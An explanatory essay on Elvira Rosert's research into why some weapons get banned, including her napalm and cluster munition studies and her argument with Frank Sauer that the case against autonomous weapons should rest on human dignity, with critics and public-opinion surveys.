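# Elvira Rosert on humanitarian norms and arms control for autonomous weapons

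## Who is Elvira Rosert, and how does she explain which weapons get banned?

Elvira Rosert is a German political scientist who studies why states ban some weapons and tolerate others that do comparable harm. Her main contribution to the debate about military artificial intelligence is two articles on autonomous weapons, written with Frank Sauer of the Bundeswehr University Munich. Rosert and Sauer argued that the case against such weapons should rest on human dignity, and that the campaign against them had borrowed too much from earlier campaigns.

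Rosert was junior professor of international relations at the University of Hamburg and its Institute for Peace Research and Security Policy (IFSH) from May 2017 to April 2026, according to the Metis Institute's *Curriculum Vitae*. In May 2026 she became Head of Strategy at the Metis Institute for Strategy and Foresight, which is part of Sauer's university. She has advised the German Foreign Office and the Defence Ministry on arms control, according to the Metis Institute's profile *Dr. Elvira Rosert*. In 2022 she and Sauer won the Bernard Brodie Prize, awarded each year for an outstanding article in the journal Contemporary Security Policy, for their work on regulating autonomous weapons.

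Sauer has a stake in the dispute. He and Rosert disclose in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that he is a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a network of academics and a leading organisation in the campaign against autonomous weapons.

### Weapons, law and norms

No treaty defines autonomous weapons, but scholars and diplomats increasingly define them by function, as weapons that select and engage targets without human intervention. UN documents call them lethal autonomous weapons systems, or LAWS. Rosert and Sauer say the best existing example is probably the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that circles over an area until it finds a target. It attacks only sources of radar signals. Missile defence systems such as Patriot, which can fire without human input, are borderline cases. Rosert and Sauer worry less about these older systems than about the spread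 of autonomous targeting to many kinds of offensive weapon.

International humanitarian law limits what armed forces may do in war, whoever started it. Under its principle of distinction, attackers must tell combatants from civilians and never deliberately target civilians. A weapon can violate that principle if it cannot be aimed at a particular military object, or if its effects spread beyond the target, during the attack or long afterwards. Lawyers may also call a weapon indiscriminate if armies could aim it precisely but typically do not.

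A second principle, the ban on unnecessary suffering, protects soldiers from especially cruel weapons. It was the basis for the first rules against poison gas and certain exploding bullets in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, but it has since lost influence. The recent treaties on landmines and cluster munitions rest on distinction, and so chiefly protect civilians. Blinding lasers are the only weapons that states have banned in recent decades because of what they might do to combatants. Using napalm against soldiers remains legal. Rosert treats this decline as the erosion of a norm, and the University of Hamburg's *Forschungsprojekte* lists her project to explain it.

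In this field, a norm is a shared expectation about how a certain kind of actor ought to behave. Governments may or may not write it into a treaty. Norm entrepreneurs are the people, organisations and states that work to establish a new norm. A few are also gatekeepers, whose choices largely determine which causes other groups take up. Rosert and Sauer (2020) explain in *How (not) to stop the killer robots* that the gatekeepers for weapons are the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch.

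The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 UN treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. Its members decide only when no state objects, and they have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now called Stop Killer Robots, is a coalition of non-governmental organisations. Nearly all governments credit it with getting the subject onto the UN's arms control agenda.

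### Why napalm and not cluster munitions

Rosert found her central puzzle in the talks that produced the CCW. By the time the talks began in 1978, states had proposed restricting seven kinds of weapon, including incendiaries such as napalm and the fragmentation weapons now called cluster munitions. A cluster munition is a container that scatters ten to several hundred small bombs over a wide area. Some of the bombs fail to explode and can kill whoever disturbs them years later.

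In October 1980 the states adopted three protocols. One prohibited weapons that injure with undetectable fragments, and another restricted mines and booby traps. Protocol III restricted incendiary weapons by forbidding their use against civilians, against military targets among concentrations of civilians, and against forests unless the enemy is using them as cover. The states adopted no protocol on cluster munitions.

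In *Salience and the emergence of international norms*, Rosert (2018) asked why napalm and cluster munitions were treated differently. She chose these weapons because they were very similar in the ways that usually explain such outcomes. Napalm burns people, often to death, and cluster munitions tear them apart; survivors of either may need treatment for life. American forces used both on a massive scale in Vietnam, so the difference cannot be explained by states giving up only the weapons they no longer want. The same diplomats discussed both weapons in the same forums, so the forums' rules cannot explain it either.

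Her answer is salience, which she defines narrowly as the amount of attention an issue receives. Research on norms had mostly treated attention as something that campaigners produce. Rosert accepts that they do, but she studies how attention affects campaigns in turn. Journalists choose what to cover before any campaign exists, and they favour stories with a triggering event and a steady supply of news. Once coverage passes a certain threshold, it generates more coverage. An issue that has been prominent before is also easier to revive, because readers recognise it. Coverage falls when interest wears out or a newer story replaces it.

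Attention of this kind affects the fate of a norm along four paths:

- Norm entrepreneurs are more likely to hear of a prominent problem, and more likely to think it worth their resources.
- The public mobilises more readily around something it already knows.
- Critics find it easier to shame governments over it.
- A framing, that is, a description of the issue that makes one feature stand out as the problem, can work only on people who come across it.

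Rosert presents salience as a missing part of the usual explanations, and not as a rival to them.

She tested this on newspapers and diplomatic records from 1 January 1945 to 10 October 1980, the day states adopted the CCW. She coded *The New York Times* and *The Guardian* for public debate, and documents from the ICRC's conferences, the UN General Assembly and the CCW negotiations for the institutions. If she was right, the two weapons should differ first in attention and then in campaigning and pressure.

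| What Rosert counted | Napalm, as a multiple of cluster munitions |
|---|---|
| Attention in the two newspapers | 7.3 |
| Protests and other mobilising events in the newspapers | 14 |
| Statements blaming or shaming particular actors in the newspapers | 8 |
| Comparisons with weapons of mass destruction | 10 |
| Attention in the UN General Assembly | 20.6 |

The order of events is more informative than the totals. During the Korean War, daily communiqués mentioned napalm without comment, as one weapon among others. Twelve months passed before anyone in the two papers criticised its users, and almost two years before readers, churches and civic groups began to protest. A single article set off the protests by describing a napalm victim in detail, which showed people the meaning of a word they had been reading every day.

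Attention to napalm collapsed when that war ended, but the issue was now familiar. The philosopher Bertrand Russell attacked the American use of napalm in Vietnam in a letter to *The New York Times* in 1963. In April 1965, the newspapers first reported an anti-war demonstration that mentioned napalm, and marches, pickets and sit-ins followed. From 1967 to 1970, they wrote more about protests involving napalm than about its use in battle. American forces also dropped cluster munitions on Vietnam in those years, but Rosert found no mention of them in the coverage of anti-war demonstrations. Cluster munitions received the most coverage in 1978, when Israel's use of American-supplied ones against civilian targets in Lebanon caused a scandal, but no further events sustained the attention.

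Framing was also part of the explanation. Speakers described napalm and cluster munitions in much the same words, such as death, injury and children. But the word "napalm" also made people think of how the weapon killed, by fire, which frightens people. Cluster munitions had no equivalent image, and Rosert found only two passages that linked them with fear.

The imbalance carried over into diplomacy. The ICRC, which reviewed suspect weapons systematically, eventually put both napalm and cluster munitions on the agenda. Successive UN Secretaries-General followed public opinion more closely and did not mention cluster munitions. U Thant called for limits on napalm in 1970, and a 1972 report was devoted entirely to it. A group of seven states led by Sweden at first sought bans on both weapons, but in 1976, after its cluster munitions proposal met resistance, it dropped the proposal and turned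 to weapons on which agreement looked more likely. By the final conference, only Mexico was still pressing for a ban on cluster munitions, and nobody submitted a draft protocol on them. Napalm kept its support, and one delegate compared an agreement without incendiaries to a fire brigade "which had forgotten to bring the hose-pipe". The persistence of the Swedish-led group and the memory of the Vietnam protests led the United States to agree at the last moment, and the Soviet Union followed.

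The sequence in Korea is good evidence that attention can come before advocacy. The large ratios are weaker evidence than they look, because Rosert counted protests through newspaper reports, and editors who care more about napalm will also report more napalm protests. The retreat of 1976 could also be explained more simply by governments fighting harder to keep cluster munitions. Armies' heavy use of both weapons shows that both were useful, but not that they were equally hard to give up.

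Rosert limits her claim about salience to cases where campaigners push for a ban, governments resist, and the issue is ethical enough to stir public opinion and not too technical. Autonomous weapons fit the first two conditions well. The third is less certain, since Rosert and Sauer describe the technology as more abstract and complex than the weapons states have banned before.

### How one ban can hold up another

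The salience study leaves open whether napalm merely drew more attention than cluster munitions or actually hindered a norm against them. Rosert takes the stronger view in her book on norms that fail to emerge, *Die Nicht-Entstehung internationaler Normen* (2019), which grew out of her doctoral thesis. Its key concept, adapted from the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, is "permissive effects", meaning that a norm against one practice can make another easier to continue.

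According to her summary for the University of Hamburg, this can happen in three ways. The first is attentional, because concern with one problem draws attention away from others, as when the UN reports focused on napalm. The second is constitutive, because the stigma on one practice makes related practices acceptable. If napalm is seen as the barbaric weapon, a bomb full of steel fragments may pass for an ordinary one. The third is regulative, because giving up one practice makes another possible. An army that renounces a weapon may look for something else to do the same job, and Rosert had earlier studied the alternatives that developers pursued after landmines were banned.

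She argues in her thesis that cluster munitions escaped a ban twice this way. In the late 1970s, the emerging norm against napalm prevented one. In the early 1990s, campaigners considered tackling cluster munitions together with landmines, but the emerging norm against landmines had the same effect. She tested the argument on several thousand newspaper articles and verbatim records of negotiations from 1945 to the end of May 2008. PRIF's *Permissive Effects of International Norms*, a project summary from the Frankfurt peace research institute where she wrote the thesis, lists her methods as content analysis and process tracing, which checks whether each link in a supposed causal chain left the expected traces.

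The claim is harder to establish than the one about salience because it depends on what would have happened without the competing norm. Rosert's own material on Vietnam contains evidence for and against it. Anger about the war extended to both weapons, but much more to napalm, as her thesis would suggest. However, attention to cluster munitions also rose moderately during the war, when napalm was most prominent, whereas simple crowding out would have reduced it.

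In 2008 a large group of states finally adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. Rosert's *Norm Emergence as Agenda Diffusion* (2019) examines how efforts to regulate them first failed and later succeeded. She and Sauer later drew on that article for several parts of the explanation, including a change in what people saw as the problem. Humanitarian groups had begun to talk about explosive remnants of war in general, and presented them as an obstacle to the recovery of whole societies after a conflict.

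Another is grafting, which means attaching a new demand to a stigma that people already accept. Landmines were already stigmatized by then, and an unexploded bomblet can kill a farmer years after the war, much like a landmine. The third part is the choice of forum. After states failed to agree in the CCW, supporters moved to a separate process, which included regional conferences where governments could learn about the issue and allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed.

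Combined with the book's account, this means that the landmine norm helped keep cluster munitions off the agenda in the early 1990s, then supplied the argument for banning them about ten years later. A successful ban can therefore help a campaign against a similar weapon by stigmatizing that weapon too, or hinder the campaign by taking up the attention it needs. Which of these happens seems to depend on timing and on how similar the weapons are. Rosert has continued to study such side effects, and published a general typology of the effects of international norms in 2024.

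### Cluster munitions for Ukraine

Rosert had traced the slow development of the norm against cluster munitions. That norm came under strain in July 2023, when the United States decided to send the weapons to Ukraine. Rosert and Sauer discussed the decision with Hendrik Simon, a researcher at PRIF, in an interview for the international law site Völkerrechtsblog.

Rosert and Sauer (2023), in *Beyond Black and White*, saw little to dispute about the law. Neither the United States nor Ukraine had joined the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, and in Rosert's view its ban had not become customary law that binds everyone. Ukraine still had to observe the principle of distinction. An American statute bars the export of cluster munitions if more than one per cent of the bomblets fail to explode, but the president can waive this restriction. The Biden administration put the failure rate at 2.35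 per cent, but other estimates were as high as 14 per cent.

Rosert explains why people argued about the decision even though the law was clear: a legal norm and a social norm can differ in reach. People sometimes overlook a breach of the law, and sometimes condemn lawful conduct because it violates what they expect of a decent state. She took the controversy as evidence that the expectation against cluster munitions extended beyond the states that had signed. President Biden's description of the decision as "difficult" also suggested this, since a government that felt no obligation would not have found it difficult.

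Sauer made the military case. Figures from Vietnam suggest that cluster munitions are about eight times as lethal as ordinary shells, and Ukraine was short of guns and ammunition, partly because its Western supporters had sent too little. He wished every state would renounce these weapons, but found it very hard to argue with a country that was fighting for survival and would have to live with the unexploded bomblets on its own soil. Rosert agreed with him "absolutely" and called the effect on the norm a secondary concern, so she evidently accepts exceptions to the rules she studies.

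She did offer a forecast, which she called an educated guess, perhaps coloured by wishful thinking. She argued that social norms hold up well when people dispute whether they apply in a given case, but much less well when people dispute whether they are valid at all. She saw no important actor questioning the reasons for the ban. The United States and Ukraine were justifying an exception, and she thought that treating cluster munitions as a last resort might even strengthen the stigma against them.

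Others were less hopeful. Chatham House's *Supplying Ukraine with cluster bombs sends the wrong message to the world* (2023) objected to the message sent to other countries, above all those that had yet to join the convention. A contributor to Völkerrechtsblog who discussed Rosert's view also saw a gap between norm and law, but a more worrying one. The contributor argued that attempts to expand humanitarian law were losing touch with what the armed forces that must apply it consider appropriate. On that reading, the treaty demands more than soldiers accept. This can be true even if Rosert is right that the public expects more than the treaty requires, because the two claims concern different groups.

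By her distinction, the norm survives when a state uses the weapon and apologises, but a state deciding that the ban was a mistake would count against her account. Lithuania came close to doing so in March 2025, when it became the first country to leave the convention, saying it needed cluster munitions for its own defence.

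## Why does she want the case against autonomous weapons to rest on human dignity?

Campaigners won the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions largely by arguing that these weapons cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, and they later made the same argument against autonomous weapons. In their 2019 article, Rosert and Sauer advised campaigners to lead instead with the human dignity argument, which holds that letting a machine decide to kill someone treats that person as an object, whoever the victim is and however accurate the machine.

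Rosert and Sauer share the worry about civilians. They think no present or foreseeable software can recognise a civilian reliably, because the concept is poorly defined and applying it takes an understanding of social context. They also favour using every valid argument against these weapons. Their advice is about emphasis, and the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Campaigners lead with the claim that autonomous weapons cannot tell civilians from combatants. In 2019 the campaign's website still warned of "tragic mistakes" that would shift more of the burden of war on to civilians.
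2. That claim depends on the state of technology. Rosert and Sauer think it unlikely, but possible, that machines will one day understand a battlefield as well as a human commander. Opponents of a ban already raise this possibility, which draws supporters into hypothetical disputes about law and engineering.
3. The claim also implies that machines may kill combatants, as long as civilians come to no harm. But combatants have dignity too.
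4. An argument about civilians invites mere limits on use. Governments could allow the weapons on the high seas, or inside designated "kill boxes", where they expect few civilians.
5. A machine has no conception of what it means to take a life. When it kills, it reduces a person to a data point. That holds for soldiers and civilians alike, in any place and at any level of accuracy.
6. Dignity therefore gives campaigners an objection that is both morally stronger and more durable, so they should put it first.

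The concern for combatants fits Rosert's research on the decline of the ban on unnecessary suffering.

The idea of dignity comes mainly from human rights law and constitutions such as Germany's, whose first article declares it inviolable. Others had already applied it to autonomous weapons. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems a threat to human dignity* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Asaro, Human Rights Watch and Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator of unlawful killings, who called the use of force by unmanned systems in law enforcement an affront to human dignity. Rosert and Sauer complained that dignity kept dropping out of the debate. When government experts in the CCW listed ten possible guiding principles in August 2018, five dealt with law and none mentioned dignity.

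### A machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier

Suppose an army has a machine that identifies combatants better than any soldier does, and a commander has to clear a village where fighters live among families. Soldiers would mistake ten civilians for fighters, and the machine would mistake two.

The argument about civilians now supports sending the machine, since that would save eight of them. The dignity argument still rules this out, because the machine would select each fighter without understanding that he is a person. On that argument, the commander should send the soldiers.

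Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, uses cases like the one with eight extra deaths against Rosert and Sauer and others who want a complete prohibition. In one, an officer fighting a just war can take a position either with soldiers who are likely to disregard the distinction between combatants and civilians, or with a machine that follows it. Kahn thinks dignity permits using the machine. In another, taking the position would also stop large-scale assaults on civilians' dignity. The available soldiers are disciplined, but the machine is even more accurate, and he thinks dignity requires the officer to use it. He argues that civilians have dignity too, and that killing them carelessly violates it. Kahn would allow autonomous weapons if they behaved as a responsible combatant would, which means attacking only out of military necessity, never targeting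 civilians and keeping incidental harm to them as low as possible.

Rosert and Sauer call it unacceptable "under any circumstances" to delegate the decision to kill, so they would have to accept the extra deaths. They never discuss this consequence. They could reply that no such machine exists, but that would considerably weaken their position, because the main advantage they claim for the dignity argument is that it would still hold if the machine did exist.

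### The objections they answer

Rosert and Sauer anticipate the charge that they set up a false choice between law and morality. They reply that the two are intertwined, but that the moral judgement comes first. Campaigners usually carry that judgement into law through the Martens clause, a provision of humanitarian law that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". Lawyers disagree about what the clause requires, so Rosert and Sauer would argue from dignity without relying on it. They keep both the legal and the moral arguments, so they are right that nobody has to choose. But they also want a legally binding ban, and diplomats would have to define what it forbids, which would reopen the legal disputes.

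A blunter objection is that it makes no difference to the dead whether a machine or a human killed them. Rosert and Sauer answer that it matters to the person dying, because a death that nobody meaningfully decided on is arbitrary. They think it matters even more to the society that does the killing. If no soldier carries the burden of having killed, that society may lose touch with its own humanitarian norms. The second answer is better because it does not depend on what victims know or feel, but it is less about the victim's dignity. It is also a prediction, which they support mainly by analogy with the way modern warfare is already less expensive and less politically damaging for democracies.

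The last objection is a practical one, that the CCW deals with humanitarian law, where dignity counts for little. Rosert and Sauer concede this but expect dignity to resonate elsewhere, for example in the UN General Assembly, and in 2019 they thought the issue was quite likely to leave the CCW. Their answer is fair, but it leaves open whether the states with the most advanced weapons would be any more receptive in another forum.

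### Is death by machine less dignified?

Some critics of the dignity argument also want a ban. Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, accepts that autonomous weapons violate dignity, but doubts that campaigners should rely on it. Dignity can mean an inviolable worth that everyone has, or a standing that humiliation can take away, and its meaning varies between cultures and periods. Other weapons that cause extreme suffering also violate it. Sharkey, a computer scientist, finds arguments about the technology's limits more convincing, and would combine several arguments.

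Rosert and Sauer reply that "civilian", "proportionality" and "unnecessary suffering" are vague too, yet humanitarian law still depends on them. This shows that dignity's vagueness doesn't rule out using it in law. But lawyers have spent decades narrowing those other terms. The ICRC, for example, has three tests for deciding when a civilian's actions make them a legitimate target. There is no such agreed test for dignity in war.

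Other critics deny that death by machine is less dignified. The political scientist Michael Horowitz, quoted in Lim's *Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), asked why an instant death from a machine's bullet should be worse than being burned or hit by a cruise missile. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, also quoted there, argues that victims will not care whether the weapon that threatens them has a crew. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, calls the moral difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory.

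Birnbacher does not persuade Lim, who thinks people can be humiliated without knowing it. Lim objects instead that the dignity argument must identify a capacity that human killers have and machines lack. The usual proposal is emotion, because only a being that can feel loss is said to understand the gravity of killing. But soldiers in combat have little time to reflect, and emotion can mislead them. In Iraq in 2007, an American helicopter gunner mistook a journalist's camera for a gun and killed eleven unarmed people. If respectful killing requires the right feelings at the right moment, much killing by humans does not meet that requirement.

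Koch (2024), in *Human Dignity and “Autonomous” Robotics*, suggests a more modest requirement that avoids this problem: whoever kills should at least be aware of killing a human being. A frightened soldier meets that condition, and a machine without consciousness does not. But the commander who launches the machine is also aware that people will die, as is the officer who orders an artillery barrage without knowing whom it will hit. So autonomous weapons seem to differ from ordinary ones in degree, by how closely a human decision is tied to a particular death. It is reasonable to care about that, but it is a less absolute position than Rosert and Sauer's.

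Koch, a moral theologian, is sympathetic to the dignity argument but admits that it rests on intuition. He also warns that armies already use other systems that reduce people to data points, and are unlikely to agree that those systems are immoral. He advises the campaign to give weight to other arguments, especially the risks to international security.

Deane-Peter Baker, a military ethicist at the University of New South Wales in Canberra, raised a different problem in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). He expects armed forces to prefer weapons that can switch between autonomous operation and remote control. When such a weapon kills someone, outsiders will not know which mode it was in, so only the operator will know whether it violated the victim's dignity. Baker grants that a hidden violation is still a violation, just as a peeping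 Tom wrongs people who never notice him. But he finds such hidden violations a strange basis for regulating war, whose rules deal almost entirely with physical harm.

Rosert and Sauer cite Baker's word "awkwardness" but answer the complaint about vagueness rather than his main point, that violations would be invisible. That problem would affect any rule requiring human control, whatever its moral basis, because inspectors would still have to find out who or what chose the target. It is therefore more a difficulty for enforcing a ban than a reason to think dignity irrelevant. Rosert and Sauer leave verification to other work.

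### Weapons aimed at objects

The dignity argument concerns attacks on people, but the usual definition of autonomous weapons includes machines that attack any kind of target. The Harpy munition, for example, attacks radars, so the argument doesn't apply to it.

The argument's scope depends on what exactly is wrong. If the wrong is that a machine selects a person as its target, the argument does not apply to the Harpy. If the wrong is any death that no human decided on, the argument applies whenever the Harpy kills a radar crew, but also when an anti-vehicle mine kills a driver. Rosert and Sauer do not choose between these readings.

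Their talk of data points fits the narrower reading better. But a ban on that basis would still let armies use autonomous weapons against radars and empty buildings, much as an argument about civilians would still let them use these weapons on the high seas. Restricting such attacks requires other arguments. One is that a munition may fail to distinguish an airport's radar from a military one. Sharkey also reports Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini's security argument that autonomous attacks on buildings and infrastructure could destabilise international relations even if they kill no one.

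### Does dignity move the public more?

Rosert and Sauer expected dignity to win support because the public's reaction to these weapons is mostly visceral and has little to do with law. As evidence of public opposition, they cited a 2013 poll in which 55 per cent of Americans opposed autonomous weapons and a 2018 poll in which 71 per cent of Germans opposed giving AI control of weapons in war. The political scientist Charli Carpenter surveyed 1,000 people for the American poll. Nearly 40 per cent were strongly opposed, according to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*. Sharkey concedes that the word "dignity" could help a campaign.

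Such polls show how many people object, but not why. Horowitz found in an experiment that opposition weakened when autonomous weapons were more useful than the alternatives. Carpenter objected in *How not to measure the public conscience* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that the experiment left out moral concerns. Horowitz replied in *Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that simple polls have their own bias, since people who dislike all weapons will oppose autonomous ones too.

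In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka tested moral concerns alongside worries about mistakes. In June 2022 they asked 999 Americans to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. A commander wants to strike a suspected training camp in a village, and can use either a drone with a human pilot or one that selects its own target. The researchers randomly varied the stated risk of each drone mistaking civilians for insurgents.

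| What respondents read | Effect on preference for the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Nothing about relative risk | 7 per cent preferred it |
| Both drones carry the same risk | Odds about twice as high as with no information |
| The piloted drone is slightly riskier | Odds about ten times as high as with equal risk |
| The piloted drone is much riskier | No significant further increase |

Together, these odds imply that support rose from 7 per cent to very roughly 60 per cent when the machine was slightly safer. Telling people that officers would answer for unlawful deaths made no significant difference. In a separate sample of 300, people who read nothing about risk guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 per cent of the time and the piloted one about 37 per cent.

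A month later, the researchers measured concern for dignity in 836 of the original respondents. They asked whether even terrorists deserve dignity, whether only humans should be allowed to kill humans, and whether an automated execution device would violate prisoners' dignity more seriously. People more concerned about dignity were less likely to choose the autonomous drone, but many seemed willing to disregard that concern if the machine was even modestly less likely to hit civilians. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 41 per cent thought killing by the autonomous drone was less ethical, but 71 per cent saw no difference between the drones in terms of dignity.

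This counts against the word "dignity" more than against the idea behind it. Some respondents wrote that killing should be done "by human hands", which is close to what Rosert and Sauer mean. Rosendorf and colleagues cite a 2020 Ipsos survey in which 66 per cent of opponents said that the weapons would cross a moral line. Not everyone was persuaded to accept the weapons, even when the machine was much safer.

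The experiment also did not test Rosert and Sauer's prediction directly. A direct test would give one group a message about dignity and another a message about civilians, then compare them. Rosendorf and colleagues randomly assigned only the information about risk and responsibility, so their results for dignity are correlations. The experiment does show that many people's opposition depends on the machine being less accurate, which is the weakness Rosert and Sauer saw in the argument about civilians. Rosendorf and colleagues advise combining the two arguments, since a campaign that relied on accidents alone could lose the public as the technology improved.

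Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* describes a later experiment in which information about targeting risks moved opinion in similar ways in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Moral conviction matters too. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, found it common in two American surveys, although some attitudes depended on outcomes, above all the protection of civilians.

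The largest recent survey found a limited but real link between a dignity-based objection and lower support for autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026, *Beyond Killer Robots*) asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. People in every country were least favourable to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention, but the average answer fell below the midpoint of the scale only in the United Kingdom. The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions had almost no association with support for military AI in general, but it was associated with lower support for the autonomous system, with a standardised coefficient of −0.17. Belief in the benefits of AI was a much stronger predictor, at 0.74. The gap between the two predictors might be smaller for an offensive weapon,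 the kind that most worries Rosert and Sauer.

In American polls from 2025 and 2026, support for autonomous weapons depended heavily on the question. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reported a Gallup poll that September in which 48 per cent opposed developing them and 39 per cent were in favour. Support rose to 53 per cent if other countries developed them first. The dignity argument applies even when a rival already has the weapons, so many of the people who opposed development cannot have held Rosert and Sauer's view firmly.

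In February 2026, during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic over military use of its systems, a survey of 1,976 adults found much broader agreement on human control. Morning Consult's *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79 per cent wanted a human always to make the final decision on lethal force, and 75 per cent said AI was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with such decisions unsupervised. Most respondents must have agreed with both statements, so the poll cannot show how many would still insist on a human if the machines became reliable. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026) reports that, in the same survey, 49 per cent favoured researching AI-controlled weapons without deploying them, and only 21 per cent favoured deployment.

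### Digital dehumanisation

The campaign's language has moved towards dignity since 2019. Stop Killer Robots now uses the slogan "Less Autonomy, More humanity" and lists "digital dehumanisation" among its main issues. The term means treating people as data for machines to process, which is very close to Rosert and Sauer's complaint about data points. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* describes the campaign's policy as a call for new law to ensure human control over force. Neither the slogan nor that description singles out civilians.

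Rosert and Sauer may not have caused the change, since Human Rights Watch, which coordinated the campaign in its early years, was already arguing from dignity in 2014. The newer theme is also broader than their proposal, covering police and border systems as well as weapons. Campaigners can therefore accept Sharkey's point that autonomous weapons are not the only technology that violates dignity, and object to the others too. But the more technologies the objection covers, the more campaigners need a further reason for weapons to have their own treaty.

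## What did Rosert and Sauer find wrong with the campaign's strategy?

By 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had been lobbying governments for seven years, but treaty negotiations had not begun. In *How (not) to stop the killer robots*, which appeared online in May 2020 and in print the next year, Rosert and Sauer put part of the blame on strategy. They argued that campaigners had copied methods that worked against earlier weapons, but that autonomous weapons are different enough to make some of those methods fail. This was partly self-criticism, since Sauer had also used the label "killer robots" and called for a ban in *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* (2016).

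The article compares the campaign with two that succeeded, against blinding laser weapons and anti-personnel landmines. Diplomats often cite both as precedents, and the two bans were achieved in very different ways. In each case Rosert and Sauer look at how campaigners presented the issue, how they dealt with other actors and which institution they used. A good framing is simple, concrete and emotional, and links the new demand to an existing stigma. Ways of dealing with other actors include shaming, which targets a government's reputation, and lobbying, which tries to change what its officials believe. The institution matters because its rules determine who may attend, speak and vote.

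| | Blinding lasers | Anti-personnel landmines | Autonomous weapons, to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message | Blinding is cruel | Mines maim civilians | Stop killer robots |
| Visible harm | Blindness, a familiar and feared injury | Lost limbs, with photographs and hospital data | No victims to show, no characteristic wound |
| Main pressure | Quiet persuasion by experts | Mass campaign and public shaming | Mass campaign, mostly online |
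| Leading states | Sweden and France | Canada | None |
| Forum | Inside the CCW | Outside the UN | Inside the CCW |
| Result | Ban in 1995, before battlefield use | Ban in 1997 | No treaty |

### How the two earlier bans came about

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and can also use them to burn out a tank's optical sensors. The same beam can blind the crew. When blinding lasers first came up in international talks in the 1970s, diplomats classed them as future weapons. They seemed less urgent than napalm, which had already burned people.

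Sweden and Switzerland revived the subject in 1986, and the ICRC took it up in 1989. By then some laser variants had been used in battle, which made the problem feel less remote. Supporters of a ban still had to answer the objection that blinding a soldier is better than killing him. They replied that the injury is permanent, that no prosthesis relieves it, and that it often leads to depression and isolation. Everyone could imagine going blind, even though few people had heard of laser weapons.

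The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991 on the technical, medical, psychological and legal questions, and the experts backed a ban. The ICRC did not rouse the public or shame governments. The United States went from opposing a ban to leading support for it. In October 1995 the CCW's members adopted a protocol, the only outright weapon ban they had ever negotiated there. France and Germany had wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of war, but in a closed meeting the United States secured a text that covers only weapons designed to blind permanently.

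Landmines were a harder case, because armies considered them indispensable and many people thought they protected borders. The ICRC and two human rights groups collected figures from field hospitals that showed, for the first time, how many people mines were injuring and where. Campaigners also used photographs of victims, pointed to the cost of clearing farmland and supporting amputees, and cited studies which found that mines had little effect on who won a war. They presented civilians as the most likely victims, "despite data to the contrary", as Rosert and Sauer remark in passing.

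The International Campaign to Ban Landmines began in 1992 and soon had more than a thousand member organisations. During the CCW's review conference, it published lists of the states obstructing a ban and the states helping. The conference agreed only on weak limits, so Canada invited governments to negotiate elsewhere. Only states that openly supported a ban had full voting rights, and decisions could be made by a two-thirds majority. They signed the convention in December 1997, fourteen months after Canada's invitation. China, India and Russia had stayed away, and the United States had taken part but tried to weaken the text.

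### What carried over and what did not

Rosert and Sauer judged that the mobilising, lobbying and coalition-building of the campaign against autonomous weapons were similar to what had worked in earlier campaigns and would probably help again. By 13 May 2020 the campaign had 160 member organisations in 66 countries. Veterans of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns briefed diplomats in Geneva and New York, and tens of thousands of experts and public figures signed open letters.

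Rosert and Sauer criticized how the campaign presented the issue. The name "killer robots" attracts journalists, who routinely illustrate the subject with the Terminator. But it also sounds like science fiction, and opponents of a ban use that to argue that the talks are premature, much as diplomats once set lasers aside as weapons of the future.

Campaigners also had nothing like the landmine photographs. Mines blow off legs and laser weapons can blind, but a person killed by an autonomous weapon dies of a bullet or a blast like anyone else. Existing law gave campaigners little to build on, because autonomous weapons do not necessarily violate either of the principles behind earlier bans. They do violate the idea that people should control weapons, but no treaty yet makes that a general duty.

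The deepest problem is that autonomy is something a weapon does rather than a kind of weapon. Two drones might have the same camera, engine and warhead, but one waits for its operator to approve each target and the other does not, perhaps only because someone changed a setting. An inspector who can recognise a landmine on sight could not tell these drones apart. The same drone might also switch between the two modes during a flight, or navigate by itself and leave the attack to a person. Rosert and Sauer expect that almost every weapons system will soon be capable of some autonomy, so no list of forbidden objects would capture it. Stigmatising a weapon requires a clear line between good and bad weapons, and autonomy comes in degrees. In a footnote, they admit that by their own argument they should stop writing about "LAWS" as a category, but say they keep the term for the reader's convenience.

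Rosert and Sauer conclude from this that a framing has to suit the issue as well as the audience. Scholars had mostly asked whether it suits the audience and the norms that audience already holds. The warning that machines will kill civilians suits diplomats very well, since they spent years hearing the same about mines, but it is a poor fit for the technology because targeting systems, unlike mines, may improve.

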